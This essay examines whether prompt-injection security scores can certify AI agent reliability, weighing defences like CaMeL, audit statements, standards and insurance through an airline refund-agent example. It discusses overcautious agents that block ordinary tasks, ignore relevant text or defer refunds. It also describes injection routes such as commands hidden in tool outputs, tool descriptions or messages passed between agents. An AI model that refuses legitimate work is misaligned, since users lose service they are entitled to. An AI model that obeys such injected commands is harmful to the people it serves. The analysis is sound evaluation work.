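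CaMeL, a widely admired defence, uses two AI models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent may use and in what order. The other reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools. A command hidden in a document therefore can't add a step to the plan. On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and left most ordinary work intact.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspected that AgentDojo made this too easy. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, and its documents rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow. Such instructions are common in real work, such as a message at checkout asking the customer to log in first. Each of AgentDyn's 60 tasks requires replanning and contains at least one helpful instruction. The table gives some results for agents based on GPT-4o.

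| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2, a filter | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT, which adjusts its plan and checks each change | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reliability scores based on these attack results would rank CaMeL first, although it completed no ordinary tasks. Across all ten versions of the GPT-4o agent that Li and colleagues tested, those that stopped the most attacks mostly completed the fewest ordinary tasks. The correlation between ordinary task completion and attack success is about 0.92.

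This doesn't mean that security always reduces reliability, because the ten versions share one model and AgentDyn's designers chose tasks that expose rigid defences. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, a defence that marks untrusted text cut successful attacks from 11.9% to 3.8%, and the agent completed one fewer of the 60 ordinary tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to teams of agents. They found that it tended to reduce task completion less as models became more capable, and that the reduction was modest for the strongest models.

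In the same study, CaMeL protected each of three agents separately, but a hidden command still got through because one agent passed it to another as if it were a trusted request. A buyer therefore can't combine the agents' separate security results into a security result for the whole system, let alone a reliability score.

Training an agent to resist attacks can sometimes improve both its security and its task completion. Li and colleagues report that Meta SecAlign, a security-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, completed 55.0% of AgentDyn's tasks, compared with 10.0% for the original, and that slightly fewer attacks on it succeeded. The size of the gain in task completion is doubtful, because *Heads of Security* (2026) gives the original model 33.7% on the same benchmark and the better of two security-trained versions 41.7%. On WASP, a test of agents that use a computer, both trained versions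 completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks than the original.

*RAISED* (2026) suggests why results vary so much. Security training can change how a model answers harmless questions, and it can make an agent abandon a task that depends on guidance in a tool's output. An agent trained to ignore such guidance will do well except on tasks that need it.

### Perfect scores for doing less

An attack fails if the agent recognises the malicious text and carries on correctly, but also if the agent throws the text away or does nothing. A test that counts only successful attacks gives all three outcomes the same score.

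*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes whether a model obeys inserted text, treats it as data, or ignores it. In one example, the model must list every university mentioned in a passage that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the inserted text, one that adds Stanford to its list has correctly treated the text as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. The paper defines security as the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which it doesn't ignore it.

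None of their 48 configurations did very well on both. Llama 3.3 70B had 96.5% fidelity but only 47.8% security, while its security-trained version had 99.3% security and 71.0% fidelity. They then tried 252 scenarios in which agents used tools:

| Agent's model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.6% |

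All three models have the same security result, so any formula that converts it into a reliability score would give them the same score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored relevant text in 46.8% of the scenarios and Gemini 3 Flash in 27.4%. These aren't failure rates for ordinary work, because every scenario contained inserted text and fidelity doesn't penalise outright refusals. They do show, though, that models with perfect security scores can differ widely in how often they ignore relevant text.

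Security test results can also hide inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions, but the researchers found in the records that the agent often put off financial actions when the request left something out. To test it properly, they had to tell it that it had enough information to act. An airline's agent that postponed every awkward refund would be hard to steal from, but it would not be reliable.

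Could a formula at least set a fair exchange rate between stopping attacks and preserving ordinary work? Hermon and colleagues show why one rate can't suit everybody. Suppose an agent finds a suspicious sentence and must either use it or drop it. Let C_sec be the cost of obeying a malicious sentence and C_fid the cost of dropping a legitimate one. Dropping it is the better choice when the probability that it is malicious exceeds

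C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If the airline loses $570 when its agent obeys a thief and $30 when it ignores an honest letter, the threshold is 5%, and the agent should drop the sentence on fairly weak evidence. If a translation company's costs are reversed, its threshold is 95%. A score that rewards the airline's agent for caution would also reward the translation company's agent for leaving out parts of the document.

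Further training can reduce this conflict, though. Hermon and colleagues took a security-trained model and rewarded it for using the inserted text as data. On an editing task left out of the training, the share of cases in which the model ignored the text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, and it still obeyed less than 1% of the insertions. Developers can apparently improve both properties once they measure both.

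### Do more capable agents resist more attacks?

A security score could still be useful if it reflected some general quality that also makes agents reliable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of attacks for checking this. In a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate agents based on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

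The researchers compared these rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the result wasn't statistically significant. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29. The company that trained a model seemed to matter more than the model's capability.

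This evidence is indirect because science questions don't measure reliability. A direct comparison requires attack results and reliability scores for the same models, but only two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, appear in both the competition and the Princeton study, which is too few to estimate a correlation.

An agent that rarely completes users' tasks can also look secure, because it may fail to complete an attacker's task too. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against undefended agents using either Claude Sonnet 3.5 or Llama 3.3 70B, but the Claude agent completed 60% of ordinary tasks and the Llama agent completed 10%.

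A more basic reason to doubt that attack results reflect a general quality is that they don't carry over well even from one kind of attack to another. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed identical malicious text either in a tool's output or in its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through the output and 74.6% through the description. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. The researchers compared all 78 pairs of the 13 models, and in 35 pairs the model that was safer on one route was less safe on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 39 reversals would be expected.

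A buyer who learns that an agent resisted commands hidden in receipts therefore knows little about whether it would resist commands hidden elsewhere, and even less about how it will treat honest passengers. Dziemian and colleagues caution against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments.

### Composite trust scores

Some researchers and vendors don't convert the security result but combine it with other measures. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds two percentages from AgentDojo:

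trade-off score = tasks completed under attack + (100 − attack success rate).

On the banking tasks, an undefended Llama model completed 29.17% under attack and let 27.08% of the attacks succeed, for a score of 102.09. An agent that did nothing would presumably score 100, because it would complete no tasks and let no attacks succeed. A security-trained model scored 123.61, although it completed fewer tasks under attack (25.00%) than the undefended one. The score is useful for comparing defences if readers can also see the task completion and attack success rates, as they can here. On its own, the score makes an agent that does nothing look nearly as good as the undefended model.

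Commercial scores combine more ingredients. Arora (2026), in *The Credit Score for AI*, introduces AURA, a framework from the security company SAFE that gives each agent an "AI Trust Score" from 0 to 100 and a green, amber or red light. It has seven inputs:

- accuracy and consistency
- explainability, meaning whether the agent can justify its reasoning in a way that people can audit
- safety and security, including resistance to prompt injection
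- reliability and resilience under stress
- latency, or how fast the agent responds
- how often people have to correct or override it
- business impact

Most of these are worth knowing. SAFE also deserves credit for including ordinary accuracy and human corrections in the score, which a pure security test would miss. Arora says that the score is neither arbitrary nor a black box, but he describes the calculation only as a weighted composite with "complicated math under the hood". He gives no weights or formula, and does not compare agents' scores with their later failures.

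The trust score depends heavily on how its inputs are weighted. Suppose, for illustration, that all seven inputs count equally and each runs from 0 to 100. The refund agent that rejects a fifth of honest claims might get 80 for accuracy and 100 for everything else. Its trust score would be 97, although its fast responses would not help a passenger whose valid claim it rejected.

A reliability score can also reward the same fault twice. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with certain strong defences were faster than undefended ones, and suggests that low latency sometimes results from excessive blocking. An agent that blocks too much could then gain points for both security and speed. A low number of human corrections is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the agent is good or that nobody is checking its work.

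Unlike a credit score, an AI agent's trust score can't be checked against outcomes. A lender can count how many people with a given credit score repaid their loans. A trust score of 87 doesn't refer to any event, so no record of the agent's later behaviour could show that the score should have been 70.

### What CVSS and EPSS predict

Computer security already has one widely used score of each type. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage that could do to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, maintains both.

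CVSS is meant to measure how severe a flaw is, and EPSS how likely it is to be exploited. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 therefore doesn't have a 98% chance of causing trouble, and attackers may never exploit it. For example, the phrase that always makes the refund agent pay has the same severity whether one person knows it or a travel forum has published it, but a thief is much more likely to use it next month if it has been published.

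The important difference for agents is that observers can check an EPSS score. Its developers fit the model to records of actual attacks and can then compare its predictions with later attacks. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 10% probability each, attackers should exploit about 100 of them. If they exploit 300, the predictions were too low by a factor of about three. Observers can't check a severity rating this way because the rating doesn't predict how often attackers will exploit a flaw.

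EPSS can't measure an agent's reliability. It predicts what attackers will do somewhere in the world, not what will happen at a particular company, and its predictions are based only on detected attacks. But it shows how developers can build trust in a score by specifying an event and a period, making a prediction, and keeping a record of the results.

Agents would be harder to score this way. The same flawed software may run at thousands of companies, so EPSS can be trained on many outcomes. Two airlines that use the same model may have different fare rules, tools and limits, so their agents' failures are less comparable.

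### The study that would justify a converted score

A converted score needs the same kind of evidence. Researchers would have to calculate scores for many agents, then measure how often each agent fails in real use.

The researchers running the study should fix the formula, the weights and the attack set in advance and deposit them with an independent party. Otherwise they could try dozens of formulas and publish the one that happened to fit the data. The agents should come from many suppliers and include some that did badly on the security test. If companies deploy only agents that score above 95, the study can't show whether agents that score 60 are less reliable.

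To measure the field failure rate, reviewers who don't know the scores would check a random sample of each agent's real decisions, including refusals, against written rules and record the severity of each failure. The configuration in the field must match the one the testers attacked, so if a supplier changes an agent's model during the study, that agent needs a new score or has to leave the study.

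Such a study would be laborious but feasible. Reviewers would have to judge 30,000 decisions, 300 from each of 100 agents. At five minutes each, this would take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. A sample of 100 agents is large enough to distinguish a moderate relationship from none. If the correlation between the scores and field reliability were 0.3, the plausible range would be about 0.11 to 0.47.

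But a correlation of 0.3 wouldn't justify a score. Predicting an agent's failure rate from its security test would then give a typical error only about 5% smaller than guessing the average for every agent. Even a correlation of 0.9 would only show that the scores rank agents well. To turn a score into a failure rate, the researchers would also have to show that agents with a predicted rate of 2% fail about 2% of the time, and confirm this on new agents from suppliers that weren't in the original sample.

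The converted score should also predict field failures better than a simple baseline, the agent's failure rate on a few hundred requests from honest users. If it doesn't, the conversion adds nothing, and the buyer should pay for the baseline test instead.

None of the benchmark studies above compares security scores with failures in the field. Sakib and colleagues made a similar comparison on a small scale within security, using results from three groups of tasks to predict which attack route would be more dangerous for each model in a fourth group of tasks. They were right 76.9% of the time, but all four groups came from the same benchmark, so the study did not test predictions about deployed agents.

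A full study may exist in private. An insurer with both test results and claims data could attempt one, although the claims would include only failures that cost someone enough to report. Neither Limebear's account of AIUC-1 nor Arora's account of AURA cites such a study, and a vendor with good results from one would have a strong reason to publish them.

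## What statement about reliability could a third party sign?

No published study supports converting security results into a failure rate, so a third party that wants to vouch for reliability needs other evidence and careful wording. Suppose the airline asks an audit firm for a signed statement about its refund agent. The firm could consider four statements, each stronger than the one above it.

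| | Statement | Access the auditor needs | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | "On 3 November 2026, the payment tool had a limit of $200 per refund and kept a log of its calls." | Live configuration and a sample of logs | The auditor saw a test copy, or somebody faked the evidence |
| Limit | "The agent cannot refund more than $200 on any booking." | Configuration, the payment tool's code and a list of everything that can move money | The agent has another way to pay, or the code has a bug |
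| Measurement | "On 1,000 requests drawn at random from last year's, configuration R7 made 12 wrong decisions. With 95% confidence, its failure rate on last year's requests is at most 2%." | Past production data, the exact configuration and logs of the test runs | The answer key is wrong, the agent could look up the answers, or the tested agent wasn't really R7 |
| Promise | "The agent will be reliable in your business." | Live production data for as long as the promise lasts | Almost any change in the agent, the passengers or the fare rules |

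An auditor who can only use the passengers' chat window shouldn't sign any of these statements. A refund of $201 would disprove the limit, but a thousand failed attempts to get one wouldn't prove it, because the auditor can't see whether the agent has another way to pay out money.

### Signing for a safeguard

Checking the control statement is ordinary audit work. The auditor opens the payment tool's settings, finds the limit and compares some logged calls with the bank's records. The statement covers only the time of the check, so it remains true even if an engineer removes the limit on 4 November. It's therefore of little use to a buyer in December.

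The auditor must also establish that a test set-up matches the deployed system before treating it as a stand-in, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An auditor who personally retrieves the live settings, instead of accepting a screenshot, avoids both relying on a mismatched test set-up and falling for the simplest kind of forgery.

The limit statement is much more useful because it contains the word "cannot". To justify that word, the auditor has to read the rule and check every way the agent could get money paid out, such as issuing vouchers or asking a second agent to pay. The auditor also has to consider timing, because if two requests for the same booking arrive at once, the tool may check both against a total of zero and pay $200 twice.

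Testing alone can miss a bug that appears only after many successful runs. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) give the example of a program with a counter that can't go above 65,535. The program works 65,535 times and fails the next time. A tester relying on these runs would become more confident with each success, but an engineer who reads the code can find the fault in minutes.

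Even if the statement about the limit is true, the airline could lose a lot of money. At 2,000 requests a day, an agent that wrongly paid $200 on every booking would cost the airline $400,000 a day without breaking the limit. The airline might therefore want the auditor to verify a daily cap as well.

### Signing for a failure rate

The measurement is the only one of the four statements that contains a failure rate. An agent that fails on 2% of requests would make 12 or fewer mistakes in 1,000 requests less than 4% of the time, so the auditor can rule out a 2% failure rate with 95% confidence. If two people each spend five minutes checking each of the 1,000 decisions, the work takes about 167 hours in total.

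The statement should define "wrong decision" so that a reader can tell exactly what is being claimed. The auditor should also attach a list of the 12 mistakes, because the eight wrongly refused claims and the four overpayments affect different people. If none of the mistakes cost anyone more than $500, the auditor can add, with 95% confidence, that mistakes costing more than $500 affect at most 0.3% of requests.

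The population is last year's requests, so the auditor doesn't vouch for next year's. The airline has to judge whether the two years' requests will be similar. The report should also disclose any earlier tests, since a supplier could otherwise hire several auditors and publish the best result. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

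### Why the promise needs conditions

An auditor could not honestly sign the promise as it stands, however much access the airline gave. Even if the auditor saw every decision the agent has ever made, the supplier could replace the model next week.

The auditor could sign two narrower statements instead. One is about the past: "From July to September, the agent wrongly decided at most 2% of your requests." To sign it, the auditor needs a random sample of live decisions and a count of all the decisions made. California's reporting rules for self-driving cars show why the count matters. Companies testing the cars report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, along with the miles driven. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements at four companies and found that ranking the companies by disengagements per mile gave a different order from ranking them by total disengagements.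 Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the researchers could no longer distinguish the trend from zero after allowing for unusually large swings between months.

The other statement is a conditional forecast: "As long as the airline keeps configuration R7, its current fare rules and a similar mix of requests, a new random sample of 1,000 should contain between 4 and 24 mistakes." This is the 95% range after observing 12 mistakes in 1,000, and it is wide because chance affects both samples. But readers can check the forecast later, and an auditor who signs many forecasts builds a track record.

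Brundage and colleagues want all audit findings to state assumptions of this kind and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. AIUC similarly recommends a record of the configuration, open findings, monitoring duties, events that require a reassessment, and a status such as "approved", "restricted" or "suspended". This would be more useful to the airline than a certificate with only an expiry date.

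### How deep should an auditor be able to look?

The most detailed current proposal on access, by Brundage and colleagues, concerns companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank how much confidence an audit deserves. Some of the group work for AIUC and other assessment organisations, so they could benefit from more auditing. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates highly uncertain.

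| Level | Usual length | Main access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Sending requests to several versions of a model; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | A partial view inside the system; logs; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
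| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models and decisions; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They said the two higher levels were not yet feasible.

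These levels measure how easily the audited company could have misled the auditor, which is separate from what the auditor claims in the four statements about the refund agent. A modest claim about a payment limit, based on direct access to the live system, can be more valuable than a failure rate based on the supplier's own logs. A buyer should therefore ask what access the auditor had as well as what the auditor claims.

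Brundage and colleagues give examples of what an auditor might conclude at each level. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that a three-week test found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither conclusion includes a failure rate in ordinary work, although the proposal counts unreliable behaviour among the risks that audits should cover.

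A refund agent is simpler than an AI company, but more parties control access to it. The airline has the past requests, the agent's supplier has the prompts and logs, and the model's developer knows whether the model has changed. To sign the measurement, an auditor needs cooperation from the airline and the supplier, and either help from the developer or an independent way to identify the model. At AAL-2, auditors would build a statistical signature of the model they tested and check the deployed model against it.

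Suppliers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since prompts may be trade secrets and logs contain personal data. Auditors in other industries deal with this by working on the company's premises, using monitored devices or letting only some team members see the most sensitive material. Software can also help each side keep its secrets from the other during an evaluation. OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production. Auditors need this protection too, because a supplier that can watch the test can prepare for the next one.

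Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without a good reason. The auditor of the refund agent could, for example, state that it can't give a failure rate because the supplier withheld the logs. If the auditor left out the reason, the refusal would look like a minor gap in the paperwork.

### Does aviation certify a failure rate?

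In a submission to CAISI, Princeton University researchers write that aviation certification "requires demonstrated reliability, not just capability", and that a similar approach would noticeably improve the security of agents. They cite DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, and IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that ties required failure probabilities to the consequences of failure.

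The reliability of aircraft systems can be stated as a failure rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and its guidance on analysing aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, has a section on calculating the average probability of failure per flight hour.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, uses five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure wouldn't affect the aircraft's operation or the pilot's workload. Higher levels require more evidence about how the developers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the program. Daniels and Tudor quote the standard's warning that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

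This omission is deliberate. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Holloway, 2015), a mailing-list post by a NASA engineer, compares the 1992 and 2011 editions of the standard. The 1992 drafters had hoped to set numerical requirements for software errors but concluded that no available method was trustworthy enough. They still allowed a manufacturer to propose a reliability model if it explained its reasons and the authority agreed. The 2011 edition dropped that permission, which Holloway says one could reasonably read as a decline in acceptance. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, takes a similar view. As quoted in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), it describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis.

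Development evidence seems to have served aviation well. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), which covers the previous edition of the standard, reports that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of a passenger jet to a software failure. But it found no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A software achieves, and cites an analysis in which Levels A and B had similar rates of anomalies. The paper predates the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings. The software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous, and checking code against requirements can't catch that kind of error.

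The Princeton comparison with aviation therefore supports strict targets for whole systems but not a measured failure rate for software. It also doesn't fit agents well, because evidence from development can show that a fixed rule like the $200 limit is reliable, but not that a language model's judgement about who deserves a refund is. The airline has to measure how reliable that judgement is, which is practical because a refund agent doesn't need to meet aviation's targets.

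### The industrial precedent has numbers, with a catch

IEC 61508 looks more promising because it defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) by failure probability. For a safety function that operates only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 means a failure probability between 1% and 10% per demand, and SIL 4 means one between 0.001% and 0.01%. (Rabanser and colleagues describe SIL 4 as requiring less than 0.001%, which is ten times stricter than the band that Daniels and Tudor reproduce.)

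These numbers again describe a complete safety function. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* reproduces an explanation from the standard's publisher that hardware wears out at rates engineers can estimate, but software fails because of mistakes in its design or use. Engineers can therefore generally show numerically that a system meets its target only for random hardware failures, and assessors usually have to judge software qualitatively. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, adds that the standard deliberately assigns no probability to design faults. Instead, it gives a component a "systematic capability", a non-numerical rating of its suitability for a function at a given SIL.

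The one exception is an annex on software with a history of use. For 95% confidence, it specifies 300 demands without a failure for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. These figures come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each band. The annex is only informative, so nobody has to follow it.

Daniels and Tudor think even that claims too much, because such statistics assume the same chance of success on every run, whereas a program's stored data and surroundings change. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Defenders of the statistics reply that nobody knows when a program will receive an input that makes it fail, so failures look random to an observer even if the program is deterministic.

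The refund agent's decisions vary between runs, so treating them as random is more natural than it is for ordinary software. But the objection about surroundings still applies fully, because new fare rules or a storm can change the failure rate overnight. Daniels and Tudor's conditions for a valid claim are a good checklist for measuring that rate: the same software version, the same hardware, the same mix of use and an effective way of noticing failures.

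### What firms already sign

Two recent services come closer to measuring performance than safeguard certificates do. On 14 October 2026, BSI launched a performance assessment for applications built on language models. According to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, BSI can test whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic content, and how well the application summarises. The assessment covers the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts and guardrails.

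BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* could support a measurement statement if the report gives the test population, the number of runs and the failures. BSI promises "defined, measurable criteria" but publishes no pass mark. The examples in its announcement are chatbots, search-based question answering and summaries, not agents that move money. An airline that bought the service would have to ask whether BSI checks the agent's payments as well as its replies.

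The schemes also differ in what the customer receives. A company that passes the risk-management assessment gets a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust. According to the announcement, customers of the performance test will get an evaluation with results, strengths and areas for improvement. A report suits performance better than a mark does, because it can state the test conditions.

Banks have long had independent experts validate the models they use for risk and compliance. The Paypers reports that Kaufman Rossin, a US accounting and advisory firm, has carried out such a validation for Bretton AI. Bretton's agents check new customers' identities, investigate possible money laundering and screen people against sanctions lists. The review covered accuracy, stability, governance, explainability, change management and monitoring. Jason Chorlins of Kaufman Rossin credited the product with combining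 a language model's reasoning with fixed rules, structured outputs and mandatory human review before any final decision.

The validation covers more of what a buyer needs than a test of safeguards alone, but the published account contains no failure rate. A bank that reads it learns that a competent outsider examined the agents' accuracy but doesn't learn the results. Because review is compulsory, the agents don't make the final decisions, so a bank considering whether to let them close cases alone would need new evidence.

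Bretton builds its own evaluations around each institution's policies, which is sensible because two banks may treat the same customer differently. For the same reason, one validation of the product can't show how often it errs at every bank. AIUC wants banks to share assurance about the provider, which is the same for all of them, and then each assess its own configured system. Sharing the expensive part would make this affordable for smaller companies too.

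### An insurer can promise what an auditor can't

Performance insurance pays when an AI system does worse than a level fixed in the policy, even if nobody sues. It is the closest a third party can come to signing a promise that an agent will be reliable in a particular business. An auditor who signed that promise would be making a claim that could turn out to be false. An insurer only agrees to pay if the agent isn't reliable, and it can set a premium that allows for the chance that it has misjudged the agent.

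The insurer must still measure the agent. Suppose the policy pays whenever more than 4% of a random sample of 300 refund decisions in a quarter are wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is 2%, the policy will pay by chance in just under 1% of quarters. If the rate rises to 5%, the airline should be paid, but about a quarter of the time the sample will contain too few mistakes to trigger a payment. A bigger sample would make the policy fairer to both sides but cost more to review.

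The parties also have to agree on who counts the mistakes. The airline's employees would have a reason to find many and the insurer's to find few, so a neutral reviewer should apply written fare rules to cases that neither side chose. Before selling the policy, the insurer needs a baseline from the same kind of test. Afterwards it needs to know about changes to the agent, because the airline could otherwise switch to a cheaper model and let the insurer bear the risk. Performance insurance therefore requires nearly everything the measurement statement does.

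Insurance has the advantage that somebody loses money if the test was poor. But the fact that an agent is insured doesn't show how often it fails. An insurer can profitably cover a bad agent by charging a high premium or setting an easy threshold, so a buyer should ask to see the threshold, the test and the exclusions. Ordinary business policies may not cover losses caused by an agent, because insurers have asked to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle those requests quickly.

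### What the law asks

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for reliability. High-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The Article doesn't set a failure rate, so standards and the provider largely determine what counts as "appropriate".

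The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't cover every agent. The list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, but not deciding airline refunds. Biometric Update reports that the EU has postponed the requirements for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some biometric systems will need an outside assessment before they go on sale. Providers of most other listed systems may assess themselves, so in many cases no third party has to sign anything.

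The supporting standards are further along for management than for performance. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced a quality-management standard, EN 18286, on 23 July and said that following it provides a presumption of conformity with the Act. That presumption legally begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, which it hadn't yet done two days earlier, according to slides by BSI (2026). The slides also show that EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a quality-management system, rather than Article 15. A company could therefore follow the standard completely without showing that its agent is accurate enough.

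DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) describes a draft international framework for designing schemes to assess AI systems. The draft was open for comment until 3 November. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a draft audit framework for trustworthy AI in July, according to usd's *A5* (2026). A common framework could make auditors' reports easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide how much reliability is enough.

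American guidance so far concentrates on methods. NIST's draft guidance on evaluation explains how to design tests and analyse results, while CAISI has summarised the recommendations it received in response to its request for information. State laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on the developers of the most advanced models, but they don't require a company that uses an agent, such as an airline using one to handle refunds, to show how often it is wrong.

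### Who should decide what is good enough?

An auditor can report that the failure rate is at most 2%, but whether 2% is acceptable is a separate decision that three kinds of institution could make.

The Princeton researchers favour official guidance that links reliability requirements to how an agent is used, as SILs link them to the consequences of a failure. A chatbot that handles money would need higher scores for consistency and safety than an internal research assistant. A published threshold would make products easier to compare and stop suppliers from choosing whichever threshold they can meet. But a customer-service agent that can pay out $20 and one that can pay out $20,000 shouldn't have the same limit on mistakes just because they do the same type of work. A standard could deal with this by setting out how to derive a threshold from the possible harm instead of giving one number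 for each industry.

AIUC would leave the decision to the company that uses the agent, because that company knows its customers, its other safeguards and the consequences of a mistake. The argument is strong as long as the company bears those consequences.

An airline often doesn't bear the loss when its refund agent makes a mistake. If the agent pays a $200 claim that the airline doesn't owe, the airline loses the money, but if it refuses a valid $200 claim, the passenger does. Suppose one in four wrongly refused passengers successfully fights the refusal, and each dispute costs the airline an extra $100. The airline then spends an average of $75 on a claim that should have cost it $200. Leaving its reputation aside, it gains an average of $125 from each wrongful refusal, so it has little reason to set a strict limit on such refusals.

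A regulator can protect people who have no say in the choice of agent, and it can make a threshold binding. But it will usually know less about each deployment and move more slowly than the technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest an intermediate arrangement for auditing AI developers, in which a non-profit body would write the rules and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, while the government would give final approval to the body's standards. They are reluctant to prescribe in much more detail which developers need which level of assurance, and they want to update such requirements as evidence accumulates.

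Who should set the limit on each type of error probably depends on who pays for it. The airline can set its own limit on overpayments, because it loses its own money. A regulator should set the limit on wrongful refusals, and a technical standard should define how to measure both. The auditor would then sign a statement giving the two error rates separately, because in a single average, a low rate of overpayments could offset a high rate of wrongful refusals.
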